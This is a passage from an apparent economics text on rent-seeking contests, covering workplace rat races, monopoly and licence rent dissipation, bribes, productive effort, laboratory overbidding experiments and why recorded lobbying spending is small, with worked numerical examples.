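If people work long hours to stand out from their rivals, they should work longer where there are more rivals. Rosenthal and Strange (2006) tested this in *Agglomeration and Hours Worked*, using the 1990 US census. Male lawyers and judges in their thirties who worked full-time averaged 50.32 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, and 48.26 in Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento. Among those in their forties, average hours differed little between the two groups of cities.

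*The Urban Rat Race* (Rosenthal and Strange, 2002), an earlier version of the work, uses a signalling model to explain why the number of rivals might matter. A worker's type determines both what they are worth to an employer and how many hours they like to work, and the cost of working other hours is proportional to the square of the difference. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a worker whose closest lower rival is d below them must work √d − d more than they would like to stop that rival from copying their hours. The overwork is 0.09 when d is 0.01, peaks at 0.25 when d is 0.25, and disappears when d is 1, because a rival that different wouldn't want to copy even the worker's preferred hours. In a large city, a worker is more likely to have a rival close enough to be worth deterring.

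So a wider gap between types doesn't always mean more overwork in this model, because workers who are much more valuable also prefer much longer hours. It did on the production line, where the high types preferred speed 2 however much more they produced. Applying Glover's prediction to a real profession therefore requires checking whether more able workers also prefer to work more.

Large cities could also have longer hours because work there is more productive, or because hard workers move there. To separate these explanations, Rosenthal and Strange counted each person's rivals, meaning people nearby of similar age and, in one version, similar pay. They also measured how much there was to gain from getting ahead. Where there was nothing to gain, people with more rivals worked shorter hours, probably because the same work was spread over more people. As the gain grew, this pattern shifted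 towards longer hours, and much more so for young professionals than for middle-aged ones or for non-professionals. The main results held when the researchers allowed for differences between more than 6,000 combinations of occupation and city.

They estimate that rivalry adds at least a standard working week a year to a young professional's hours in the largest cities, which they call a large effect. Spread over the year, that is about 50 minutes a week, less than half of the two-hour weekly gap between young lawyers in the two groups of cities.

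The earlier version also finds that the extra hours due to rivalry reduced young professionals' hourly wages. This fits a rat race, because people produce less per hour when they are tired or staying late to be seen. Rosenthal and Strange are careful not to conclude that the hours are inefficient. Inefficiency is an assumption of their signalling model, and in reality long hours might offset some other distortion, such as taxes that discourage work.

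An ordinary promotion contest could also produce these results, although the effect of having more rivals is some evidence against the simplest kind. In a Tullock contest for a single prize, each competitor spends less when there are more competitors, whereas young professionals with many rivals worked more. But large cities also have more senior posts to compete for, and the census doesn't record how many were open to each person.

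### Telling the accounts apart

All these accounts predict long hours early in a career, so asking what would make the hours fall is a more useful way to tell them apart. The table applies each account to a law firm.

| Change | Rat race | Career concerns | Audition | Promotion contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm learns how willing each recruit is to work | Hours fall | No change | No change | Little change |
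| Everyone learns how talented each recruit is | No change | Hours fall | Hours fall | Depends on how equal the rivals are |
| Partners stop sharing profits | Hours fall | No change | No change | Changes only if the prize does |

Few firms will run these experiments, but some comparisons come close. If Landers and colleagues are right, firms that divide profits equally should demand more from associates than similar firms that pay each partner by results. If recruits know their own type, the preferred hours they report confidentially in their first month should predict how much they work as partners. In an audition, by contrast, recruits shouldn't be much better than the firm at forecasting who will make partner.

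A firm's promotion records can also show whether, among associates whose work the partners rated equally highly, those who worked more hours were more likely to be promoted. In an audition they shouldn't be, because hours matter there for what they reveal about talent, which the partners already know. In a rat race they would be, even if the extra hours went into dull work that nobody examined closely. The same would be true if the firm simply rewarded hours, so this comparison can distinguish an audition from the other two contests but can't distinguish a rat race from a contest that rewards hours.

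The hours people work depend on more than their willingness to work. *Gender Gaps in Performance* (Azmat and Ferrer, 2012) finds that male associates in the United States bill 10% more hours than female associates. The different effects of having young children on men and women, and differences in how much they want to become partners, explain a large part of the gaps in performance. A firm that uses hours to measure motivation will therefore sometimes mistake childcare responsibilities for a lack of motivation.

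A choice of schedules provides a more direct test of whether long hours are an audition or a rat race. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the law firm Lathrop GPM introduced separate tracks on which associates bill either 1,600 or 1,900 hours a year. The shorter track pays less, but the managing partner said that the opportunities for partnership were the same. If associates on both tracks reveal their talent at the same rate per hour, those on the shorter track need about eight years and four months to show as much as the others do in seven. If the hours are an audition, they should become partners later but just as often. In a rat race, choosing 1,600 hours would itself count against them, so they would become partners less often even after billing the same total.

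Limiting working hours would save wasted effort if the long hours are a rat race, but it would take firms longer to identify good partners if the hours serve as an audition.

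## Deciding how much of the spending is a social loss

The amount competitors spend on a contest rarely equals the loss to society. To find that loss, an analyst has to subtract spending that only transfers money between people or that produces something people want, and add any harm to people outside the contest. Economists first made this calculation for monopoly.

### The cost of winning a monopoly

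Suppose demand for a good is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competing firms would sell 80 units at a price of 20. A monopolist maximizes profit by selling 40 units at 60, for a profit of 1,600. The profit comes from buyers, who pay 40 more per unit than they would under competition. Buyers also go without another 40 units, which they value at 40 each on average and which would cost 20 each to make. The value lost on those units is 800, and nobody gains from this pricing loss.

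Economists used to count only the pricing loss, and it looked tiny. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, quotes two estimates for the United States, 0.07% and 0.01% of gross national product (GNP). The economist Harvey Leibenstein suggested that sheltered firms were also losing money through slack management, but Tullock doubted that owners would pass up the profit. He argued instead, in "The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft" (1967), that firms spend money to get and keep their monopolies. If a firm pays 99 to drive out its rivals and then earns 100, its profit is only 1, so a researcher who looks for monopolies by their high profits will miss it.

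Theft works in a similar way. A thief who takes a radio only moves it to a new owner, but the thief's time and the owner's locks are real costs. The cost of winning a monopoly therefore belongs in the social loss along with the pricing loss. If the firms spend only on things with other uses, such as lawyers' time, the total in the example depends on how hard they compete:

| Contest for the monopoly | Spending | Pricing loss | Total loss |
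|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody spends anything | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Two firms in a Tullock contest, r = 1 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Full dissipation | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |

Full dissipation triples the usual estimate here, but the multiple depends on demand. By Corchón's formula, if a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by 2%, the monopoly profit equals the pricing loss, so full dissipation only doubles the estimate.

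The spending matters most relative to the pricing loss when the price rise is small. If a licensing rule raised the price from 20 to 30, the pricing loss would be only 50, but firms would be competing for a profit of 700. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974) applied this reasoning to Arnold Harberger's older estimate, which assumed that monopoly raised prices by about 6%. At that price rise, a pricing loss of 0.1% of GNP implies that firms compete for profits of about 3.3% of GNP. Posner did not trust either figure, because Harberger had identified monopolies by their high profits.

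Counting the spending can also change which policy looks better. Suppose the monopolist could charge buyers what each unit was worth to them. It would sell all 80 units, the pricing loss would disappear, and its profit would rise to 3,200. Under full dissipation the total loss would also be 3,200, compared with 2,400 for a monopolist who charges everyone the same price. Posner used this argument against the view that this kind of price discrimination is harmless. In this example, price discrimination raises the total loss only if firms use up more than half of the profit.

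Buyers may spend money too, like the owner who buys locks. Suppose a consumer group opposes a single firm in a Tullock contest with r = 1. The firm has 1,600 at stake and the buyers have 2,400. Together they spend 960, and the firm wins 40% of the time, which adds an expected pricing loss of 320 and brings the total to 1,280. In the other 60% of cases no monopoly forms, so a study of existing monopolies would miss the 960 that the two sides spent.

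### When the whole rent counts as a loss

Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, and Posner treated the cost of competing as equal to the whole rent. Higgins and colleagues read Tullock's 1967 article as doing the same.

In his calculation, Posner assumes that anyone can try to become a monopolist, so firms keep spending until their expected profit is zero. He also assumes that the resources they use don't become more expensive as firms demand more of them. Posner counts the losers' spending as well as the winner's. If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth 1 million dollars, each will spend 100,000. The winner makes a profit of 900,000, but together the firms have spent the full million. He suggests that these costs had escaped notice because most of them go into failed attempts.

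Krueger's model shows how the rent can turn into lost output. Suppose a farm worker produces 10, and distributing all the imports that the government allows takes ten people and brings in 300. Those ten would earn 30 each, so others leave farming to seek import licences until 30 people share the 300 and each can expect 10, the same as on a farm. The rent is 200, which is the 300 minus the 100 that the ten necessary distributors could have earned by farming. The other twenty people would have produced 200 on farms, so the lost output equals the rent. Krueger adds that the rent somewhat overstates the loss if each extra farm worker produces less than the last.

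The waste can look like ordinary business. If the government hands out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm may expand a plant that is already partly idle. If every wholesaler who applies gets a share, too many small wholesalers start up.

Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 came to 7.3% of national income, with about 70% of them from import licences. For Turkey, she used a sample of goods imported in 1968, which cost 1,443 million lira including duties and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. Scaled up to all imports, this is about 15% of GNP. Allowing a 100% markup would halve the estimate to about 7.5%.

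Both estimates measure the size of the prize. Krueger counted them as a loss, in addition to the pricing loss, only if people compete for the rents, and she considered the degree of competition very hard to measure. Even with competition, the dissipation rate may be below 100%. At a rate of 50%, the loss would be about 3.7% of national income in India and, with her original markup, about 7.5% of GNP in Turkey.

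Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, gave a much larger estimate, 30–45% of GNP in 1980–81, after including controls on capital, goods and labour markets. They too assumed that the cost equals the value of the rents, so their figure is better evidence of what the rents were worth than of what people spent. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because people deny that any rent seeking took place, as *Rent Seeking* points out.

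The loss can also exceed the observed rent. In the model of Heijdra and Heijnen (2021), in *Efficiency and Equity*, people who compete for monopoly profits do less productive work, which shrinks both the economy and the profits. Suppose 100 people can each earn a wage of 1, and monopoly profits would add 25 if they all worked. If everyone is equally good at rent seeking, 20 of them stop working and share a profit that has shrunk to 20. Total income falls from 125 to 100, a loss of 25, although the observed rent is only 20. The loss is larger because the monopolised good sells for more than the wages it takes to make it, so each worker who leaves reduces total income by more than their wage.

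### Bribes and other transfers

In the all-pay auction, two equal firms together spent, on average, the full value of the licence on bribes. If they paid in cash, the official received everything they spent, so the bribes themselves used up no resources.

Krueger and Posner point out that bribes make the official's post worth competing for. Suppose the post brings in bribes worth 100 on top of normal pay. Two candidates in a Tullock contest with r = 1 would together spend 50, and with free entry the total could be close to 100. In Krueger's account, candidates may take extra degrees or stay unemployed while they wait for an appointment. This second contest happens only if candidates expect the bribes. An official already in the post when the bribes began receives a windfall, though the next vacancy will probably attract more applicants.

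Real lobbying often mixes bribes with other costs. If firms spend 60 on cash bribes and 40 on lawyers and trips to the capital, the direct loss is 40. If candidates for the official's post then compete for it by using up resources worth half of the bribes, the total loss is 70.

Part of a lobbyist's fee can also be a transfer. If a lobbyist charges 300 for work she would have done for 200, society loses only the 200, which is what her time was worth elsewhere. The remaining 100 is her own rent, and others may compete for it by trying to become lobbyists.

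Posner makes a similar distinction between two ways of assigning a television licence. Applicants at a hearing pay for lawyers and experts, whereas the winner of an auction pays the public. Even if the amounts are equal, the auction wastes less, unless bidders spend heavily trying to rig it.

These corrections apply only to the social loss. An analyst calculating the equilibrium should still include bribes and fees in full, because they are costs to the competitors who pay them.

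### Effort that produces something

Some effort benefits people outside the contest. When regulation kept American air fares high, airlines competed by improving their service until their costs matched the fares. Posner estimated the total loss from this regulation at about a fifth of the industry's revenue, but he accepted that some of the spending was not pure waste because passengers liked the better service. They must have valued it at less than it cost, though, or the airlines would have offered it without regulation. If extra service that cost $100 was worth $60 to passengers, the loss was $40.

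An employer can sometimes design a contest that wastes no effort. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that a promotion tournament with a well-chosen prize gives workers who don't mind risk a reason to put in the efficient amount of effort.

For example, suppose two workers each produce an output equal to their effort plus luck, and an effort of e costs e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. The worker with the higher output gets a prize of W and the other gets nothing. If the difference in their luck is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, one more unit of effort adds W/2 to a worker's expected prize and costs e, so each worker chooses an effort of W/2.

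| Prize | Effort each | Total output | Total effort cost | Dissipation rate | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 75% | 0.75 |

With a prize of 2, the workers' effort costs half as much as the prize and there is no social loss. With a prize of 1, the dissipation rate is lower, but society loses 0.25 because the workers work too little. A prize of 3 causes the same loss because they work too much.

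The table assumes that all the effort goes into useful output. If an employee wins promotion partly by flattering the boss or undermining a colleague, that part of the effort is closer to lobbying.

### Prizes that grow with effort

In other contests, effort makes the prize larger but adds less than it costs. Suppose the prize starts at V and each unit of effort adds b to it, where b is less than 1. If total effort is X, the prize is V + bX. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, someone who puts in x of the total has an expected payoff of

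(x/X)(V + bX) − x = V · x/X − (1 − b)x.

This is the same as a contest for a fixed prize of V in which each unit of effort costs 1 − b instead of 1. Total effort is therefore V(n − 1)/(n(1 − b)), which also follows from a more general condition in Corchón. After subtracting what it adds to the prize, each unit of effort costs society 1 − b. The net loss is therefore V(n − 1)/n, exactly what it would be if effort produced nothing. With two competitors and V = 100:

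| b | Total effort | Added to the prize | Net loss | Effort as a share of the final prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 250 | 200 | 50 | 83% |

Competitors put in more effort because they get back b, on average, for each unit of it. The net loss is the same in every row, so an analyst who looked only at the last column would be wrong to conclude that waste rises as effort becomes more productive.

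The loss stays the same only because every unit of effort adds the same amount. In *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, Chung (1996) points out that when a competitor's effort enlarges the prize, it increases what rivals could win but reduces their chance of winning. The overall effect on efficiency is therefore not obvious, but Chung shows that total effort is still excessive.

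To see how this can happen when the first units of effort are the most productive, suppose the prize is 20√X, so that it is worth nothing without effort. One more unit adds 10/√X to the prize, so the best total effort is 100, which produces a prize of 200. But competitors also care about the average return on effort, 20/√X, because someone who puts in more gets a larger share of what everyone's effort has produced. With n competitors, the return that each of them sees is a weighted average:

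((n − 1)/n) · 20/√X + (1/n) · 10/√X.

They increase their effort until this equals 1.

| Competitors | Total effort | Prize | Prize minus effort | Loss compared with the best total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 | 25 |
| 5 | 324 | 360 | 36 | 64 |
| Very many | 400 | 400 | 0 | 100 |

Two competitors put in 225 units of effort but waste only 25. Banning this contest would make society worse off by 75, whereas banning the earlier contest, in which each unit of effort added a constant b, would save 50.

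The table treats the number of competitors as fixed. *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2007) lets people decide whether to enter before they choose their effort. The usual view that dissipation rises with the number of potential competitors and the productivity of their effort then holds only when participants are relatively weak. An analyst should therefore find out how many people actually compete, not just how many could.

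These calculations also leave out people who benefit without competing. Suppose each unit of effort adds 0.5 to the prize and brings outsiders a benefit of s. In the example with two competitors and V = 100, total effort is still 100, so the net loss is 100(0.5 − s). If s is 0.3, the loss falls from 50 to 20. If s is 0.7, society gains 20 from the contest, and more effort would increase the gain.

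In *The Rent-Seeking Society*, Tullock (2005) discusses the complaint that patents lead teams to duplicate each other's work, but argues that competition can also lead to too little research. Someone with a one-in-three chance of winning a patent will invest at most a third of its value. If the patent is worth 90 and the research costs 40, a researcher who expects two equal rivals will stay out, even though the project would be worthwhile for a team working alone.

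### Common accounting errors

| Error | Correction |
|---|---|
| Adding the monopoly profit to the cost of winning it | Count it once. Under full dissipation, firms spend the 1,600 that buyers overpay, so the total loss in the example is 2,400 and not 4,000. |
| Comparing one-off spending with a single year's profit | Value the privilege over its whole life. A profit of 1,600 a year for ten years is worth about 12,400 today at 5% interest. |
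| Counting only the winner's spending | Include the losers and anyone who spent money to oppose the winner. |
| Counting only money | Value unpaid time by its best other use. A candidate who studies for 500 hours and could have earned 20 an hour gives up 10,000. |
| Treating every payment as a loss | Subtract bribes, auction payments and suppliers' rents, then add what people spend competing to receive them. |
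| Using the whole rent as the loss | Estimate the dissipation rate from the number of competitors, their relative strength and the role of luck. |
| Valuing useful output at what it cost | Use what it is worth to the people who receive it, and leave out anything competitors would have produced anyway. |
| Ignoring what the contest reveals about people | Credit the information only if it improves decisions, as when long hours help a firm choose good partners. |

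## Checking the calculation against how people behave

The formulas assume that competitors find their best response and care only about the prize and the resources it takes to win. Real contests rarely allow a direct test, because outsiders can't see how much effort each side puts in. In a laboratory, researchers set the prize and record every choice.

In a typical experiment, four people compete for a prize of 120 tokens, which they can later exchange for cash. In each round everyone receives 120 tokens and secretly decides how many to spend. A computer draws the winner, and each person's chance equals their share of the total spending. Players keep what they don't spend, see the result and play again, often for 20 or 30 rounds. Many experimenters reshuffle the groups each round to make collusion harder. This is a Tullock contest with r = 1, so in equilibrium each person spends 22.5 tokens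 and the dissipation rate is 75%.

### What people spend

Millner and Pratt ran the first experiment of this kind in 1989. Pairs of people competed for 8 dollars, and in equilibrium each person would spend 2 dollars. They spent 2.24 dollars on average, 12% more than that, so the average pair used up 56% of the prize instead of 50%. Individual choices varied widely, although equilibrium spending is the same for everyone.

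Most later experiments found a larger excess. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, pooled 30 studies, of which 28 found significantly more spending than in equilibrium. The median excess was 72% of the equilibrium amount. Some of the studies report several results, and grouping all 39 by the number of players gives:

| Players | Results | Median excess | Equilibrium dissipation rate | Rate at the median excess |
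|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 51% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 5 | 66% | 67% | 111% |
| 4 | 13 | 90% | 75% | 143% |

In laboratory contests with three or more players, the typical group spends more than the prize is worth, which competitors who judge their chances correctly can't do on average. In several studies, participants lost money overall.

The three results for larger groups are more extreme. In an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, nine people competing for 1,000 tokens spent 326 each, almost three times the prize in total. In equilibrium each would have spent 99. People in groups of two and four spent 325 and 302 each, so spending hardly changed with the number of rivals, although under the formula each person should spend less as rivals are added. The finding that young professionals with more rivals work longer hours is therefore weaker evidence against an ordinary promotion contest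 than it would be if people followed the formula.

Sheremeta estimates by regression that each extra player adds about 20 percentage points to the excess, and that raising the endowment by the value of the prize adds about 43 points. He concludes that experimenters should expect an excess of about 22% when two players have endowments equal to the prize. But his coefficients give 43%, and entering one player instead of two gives 22%.

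In a 2016 comment on Sheremeta's review, also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Chowdhury and Moffatt reanalysed his data without assuming that the endowment has a constant effect. Their estimates imply that two players spend 9% less than the equilibrium amount when the endowment is half the prize and 48% more when it equals the prize. The excess peaks at 65% when the endowment is 1.46 times the prize and falls to 41% when it is twice the prize. The rise is better established than the fall, because the peak is close to the upper end of the data.

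*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024), a further comment on the same data, adds a measure of each country's ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity. People in more diverse countries spent less, but the data cover only five countries, which differ in many other ways. With this measure included, the excess is about 45 percentage points higher in contests that people play only once. That fits the idea that experience reduces overspending, although five of the seven one-off results come from a single study. Neither reanalysis could give more weight to the more precise studies, because many studies don't report the necessary figures.

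### Other kinds of contest

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, report that people also overspend in all-pay auctions with more than two players, but not necessarily with two. In equilibrium, equal competitors together spend the full value of the prize on average, so if they spend more than that, they lose on average. In theory, two equal players should choose every amount up to the value of the prize equally often, but people tend to choose either very low or very high amounts.

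In rank-order tournaments, average effort is usually close to the equilibrium level. The formulas may therefore be more accurate for a sales competition than for a lottery-like contest over a licence.

Experiments also confirm the discouragement effect, in which the weaker competitors in an unequal contest cut back most. Practice usually reduces overspending in single-round contests, but not in some contests with several battles, such as the tug-of-war.

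### Pleasure in winning

Some people may enjoy winning for its own sake. If a win is worth w on top of a prize of V, the equilibrium is the same as for a prize of V + w, so spending rises by a fraction w/V.

Sheremeta tested this by ending an experiment with a contest for a prize of zero. More than 40% of the participants still paid to compete, and they tended to be the people who had spent more in the earlier rounds (correlation 0.31). In those rounds, four players competed for 120 tokens and spent an average of 34.1 each instead of the calculated 22.5. To explain all of the excess, winning would have to be worth another 62 tokens, about half the prize.

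Some participants may have paid because they were confused or thought the experimenter expected it. A fixed pleasure in winning would also raise spending by the same percentage in groups of every size, but the actual excess is larger in bigger groups.

People may also want to finish ahead of the others, which makes a rival's loss attractive in itself. In another experiment that Sheremeta reviews, 67% of participants behaved as if they cared about their relative earnings. People spent less when they could see photographs of their opponents.

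### Noisy choice

People may instead make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, they choose better options more often than worse ones. Someone completely confused picks every amount up to the limit with equal probability, and so spends half the limit on average.

Sheremeta used this to design a test with four players and a prize of 120. Players spent an average of 29.3 when the limit was 60 and 21.0 when it was 40, close to the averages of 30 and 20 that random choice would produce. The equilibrium was 22.5 in both cases, so the lower limit turned overspending into slight underspending, which pleasure in winning can't explain.

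Noisy choice also explains why people overspend by more in larger groups. The equilibrium amount per player falls as the number of players grows, but the average of random choices doesn't, so the gap between them widens. Players also lose little by making mistakes. If the other three players each spend 22.5 tokens, someone who spends 45 instead of 22.5 lowers their own expected gain only from 7.5 tokens to 3. A lucky draw can hide even that loss, so people learn slowly.

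A larger endowment also makes people richer, which may change how much they want the prize. Chowdhury and Moffatt describe an experiment in which some participants received extra money that they couldn't spend on the contest. These participants spent less on the contest, which noisy choice alone wouldn't predict. According to Sheremeta, people also spend less when they have earned their endowment than when the experimenter gives it to them, so laboratory results probably overstate how much people would spend of their own money.

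### Misread probabilities and presentation

People often treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. Under a standard formula for this bias, two players would spend a total of 26% of the prize instead of the usual equilibrium's 50%, and fifteen would spend about 107% instead of 93%. Predicted spending stays below the usual equilibrium until there are about twelve players, so this bias can't by itself explain why groups of two to four overspend. Some researchers have fitted their data well by combining this bias with pleasure in winning.

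Chowdhury and colleagues note that the way researchers present a contest also affects spending. In an experiment in Britain and the United States, groups of four competed for 160 pence, with an equilibrium spend of 30 each. Participants who read a formula for their chance of winning spent 51.7 on average, while those who bought numbered raffle tickets and saw the winning number spent 40.7. The raffle format therefore halved spending above the equilibrium, from 72% to 36%. A difference appeared in the first round, so it didn't come only from learning.

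Sylwestrzak (2025), in *Overbidding in contests*, tested a smaller change online with 222 people. Teams of three competed in pairs for 20 rounds, and each person could spend up to 1,000 tokens a round. The prize each round was 3,000 tokens, which team members divided equally. For some teams, the response box started with a default of 1 token, which they could change to any other amount.

| Average spending per team | No default | Default of 1 token |
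|---|---|---|
| One team wins the whole prize | 1,371 | 1,681 |
| The two teams share the prize in proportion to spending | 1,466 | 1,176 |

The low default reduced spending when the teams shared the prize but increased it when one team won everything. Sylwestrzak suggests that in the winner-take-all contest, where people want to win and fear losing, the low default may have led them to spend far more than the default amount to improve their chances. Each version had only eight to eleven pairs of teams, so a few unusually competitive pairs could have affected the result.

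All four averages are far above the equilibrium of 250 per team. The equilibrium is low because each member pays the full cost of their own tokens but gets only a third of the team's prize, which gives them good reason to let teammates pay. The predicted dissipation rate is 17%, but the actual rates were between 78% and 112%. Team members in this experiment free-rode much less than the theory predicts.

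### Overconfidence

It may seem obvious that overconfident people spend more. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, show that it depends on the number of competitors. In their model, everyone believes that their own effort counts λ times as much as it really does. With r = 1 and a constant cost of effort, each of n equal competitors spends

λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)².

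For a prize of 100, total spending is:

| Competitors | λ = 1 (no bias) | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| 5 | 80 | 99 | 111 |
| 10 | 90 | 122 | 149 |

Overconfidence makes two competitors ease off, because each already has an even chance and believes they are ahead. In a larger field, each starts with a small chance, so overconfidence makes extra effort seem more worthwhile. With five competitors and λ = 1.5, each thinks their chance is 27% instead of 20%, which is enough for their combined effort to use up almost the whole prize.

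Overconfidence can't explain overspending when only two people compete. In groups of four, no amount of overconfidence raises spending by more than a third, but the median excess in the experiments is 90%. Overconfidence may matter more outside the laboratory, where people compete with skills they can misjudge and decide for themselves whether to enter. In the model, more confidence always attracts more entrants. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris suggest testing these predictions in a laboratory but haven't yet done so.

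### Why recorded lobbying looks so small

Outside the laboratory, the formulas often seem to predict too much spending. In 1972 Tullock asked why American politics attracted so little money when government decisions were worth so much. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, give later examples:

| Industry | Campaign contributions | Value of the policy |
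|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million (2000) | $134 billion in contracts (2000) |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million (2000) | $1.7 billion in subsidies (1999) |
| Dairy | $1.3 million (2000) | Almost $1 billion in price supports (2002) |
| Sugar | $192,000 (1985) | More than $5 billion over five years |

Some of the gap comes from comparing contributions with the full value of the contracts. Defence firms have to supply goods and services in return for the 134 billion, so only part of it is rent. But even if the rent were 5% of the contracts, or 6.7 billion, the contributions would be only 0.2% of the rent.

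Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, offer one explanation for both puzzles. They extend the idea, used earlier for shared prizes, that people value the first dollar more than later ones. With r = 1 and a constant cost of effort, the dissipation rate in a winner-take-all contest is then

((n − 1)/n) · v(Z)/Z,

where Z is the prize in dollars and v(Z) is what it is worth to the winner. As Z grows, v(Z)/Z falls, and the dissipation rate falls with it. For example, suppose two people value a prize of Z dollars at 10√Z:

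| Prize | Total spending | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $10 | 250% |
| $25 | $25 | 100% |
| $10,000 | $500 | 5% |
| $1 billion | About $158,000 | 0.016% |

The same two people overspend on a laboratory prize but spend almost nothing, relative to its value, on a large political one. If competitors share the prize instead, the rate becomes ((n − 1)/n) · v′(Z/n), where v′ is the value of one more dollar. In this example, compared with giving the whole prize to one winner, sharing it lowers spending when there are two competitors, leaves it unchanged when there are four, and raises it when there are five. This may help explain why experiments disagree about which kind of contest leads to more spending.

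The explanation's main assumption is doubtful in both settings. Laboratory participants spend the same money they hope to win, so it is hard to see why they would value a dollar won so much more than a dollar spent. A company's shareholders should also value the last million of profit about as much as the first. Dickson and colleagues suggest that the model fits people who want something besides profit, such as a manager seeking prestige. The model may therefore describe the people who run a lobbying campaign better than it describes the firm that pays for it.

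Ansolabehere and colleagues' simpler explanation is that contributions buy little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how members of the US Congress vote, and in about three out of four tests, contributions had no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction from the one expected. In their own analysis, the effect disappeared once they compared each legislator's votes with that legislator's votes at other times. Legal limits can't explain the low spending, because only 4% of contributions from political action committees were at or near the maximum. About 21 million people gave money in the 2000 election, at an average of 115 dollars each, and few of them can have expected a personal return. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore regard most contributions as political participation, closer to charity than to investment.

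Striking examples also tend to be successes. Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics* (2013) summarises Ansolabehere's argument that some firms spend heavily and get nothing while others spend little and win a great deal. If 100 firms each spend 1 million and one of them wins 110 million, the winner receives 110 times what it spent, but the firms as a group gain only 10%. In Cato Unbound's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* (2013), Ansolabehere concludes that returns from politics are similar to those from other investments.

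The theory itself gives more reasons for low spending. A strong favourite may discourage its rivals, and risk aversion lowers spending too. Members of an industry may each wait for the others to pay. If a policy worth 1 billion benefits 100 equal firms, each has only 10 million at stake. Two such industries competing with r = 1 would spend 5 million between them, or 0.5% of the prize, although Sylwestrzak's teams show that real groups may free ride much less than this. Rivals who meet repeatedly may also agree to hold back. In laboratory contests, two competitors who can talk to each other usually spend almost nothing.

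Finally, campaign contributions are only part of the cost, which also includes lobbyists' fees, executives' time, jobs for former officials and the idle factories that firms build to qualify for licences. Economists have looked for indirect signs of these costs, such as the number of lawyers in a population or of lobbying-related jobs in capital cities, but these don't give a total. For oil and gas, a dissipation rate of 50% on one year's subsidies would require spending of 850 million, about 25 times the recorded contributions. Unrecorded costs could conceivably make up much of that difference. For sugar, the same rate over five years would require about 13,000 times the recorded amount, so unrecorded costs are very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

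### How far to trust a computed rate

In a small contest with one winner and inexperienced competitors, the computed rate is probably too low. The laboratory medians suggest multiplying it by about 1.5 for two competitors and 1.9 for four. But average spending in the two-player experiments ranged from 1% to 105% above equilibrium, so if the computed rate is 50%, the actual rate could be anywhere from about 50% to just over 100%.

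Suppose four equal research teams compete for a grant worth 120,000, and r is 1. The formula predicts total spending of 90,000, and overspending at the laboratory median would raise this to 171,000. Experienced teams that pay for their own time would probably spend less than that. Teams that kept losing so much would stop applying, unless they misjudged their costs or benefited from the work in other ways.

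For a large political rent, the computed dissipation rate may be much too high. An analyst can give a range, from recorded spending plus a cautious estimate of unpaid time up to the equilibrium prediction. If a rent of 100 million attracts 2 million in recorded spending and the formula predicts 50 million, reporting only 50% would be misleading. Interviewing the competitors about their staff time and failed bids would then improve the estimate more than refining the model.

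Predictions about which contests waste more are often safer than predictions of exactly how much they waste, but they need checking too. Experiments support the prediction that unequal competitors discourage each other. They give much less support to the prediction that each person spends less when there are more competitors, so an analyst who relies on it may badly underestimate how much waste extra competitors add.

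## Changing the prize and the price of effort

An organiser who wants less waste can change what competitors stand to win or what their effort costs them.

### A smaller prize

In a Tullock contest where each unit of effort costs the same, halving the prize halves total spending and leaves the dissipation rate unchanged. With two competitors and r = 1, cutting the prize from 100 to 50 lowers spending from 50 to 25, half the prize in each case. Free entry raises the dissipation rate to 1, and a smaller prize attracts fewer people. If entry costs 4, a prize of 100 attracts five people and a prize of 36 attracts three, and in both cases their total spending on entry and effort equals the prize.

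Sometimes the part taken out of the prize goes to people outside the contest. In the monopoly example, the winning firm charged 60 for something that cost 20 to make, and earned 1,600. If the government capped the price at 30, the profit would be 700. Two firms competing for the monopoly with r = 1 would then spend 350 instead of 800, and the pricing loss would fall from 800 to 50, so the total loss would drop from 1,600 to 400. Buyers would gain, but each firm's expected payoff would fall from 400 to 175, which gives the firms a reason to fight the cap. If they lobby the price regulator instead of lobbying for the licence, they will still be wasting resources.

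Organisers often control only part of the prize. If a partnership is worth 60 in extra pay and 40 in prestige, halving the extra pay shrinks the total prize by 30%. A smaller prize can also do harm when the effort is useful, as in the promotion tournament where cutting the prize from 2 to 1 made people work too little.

### Several prizes instead of one

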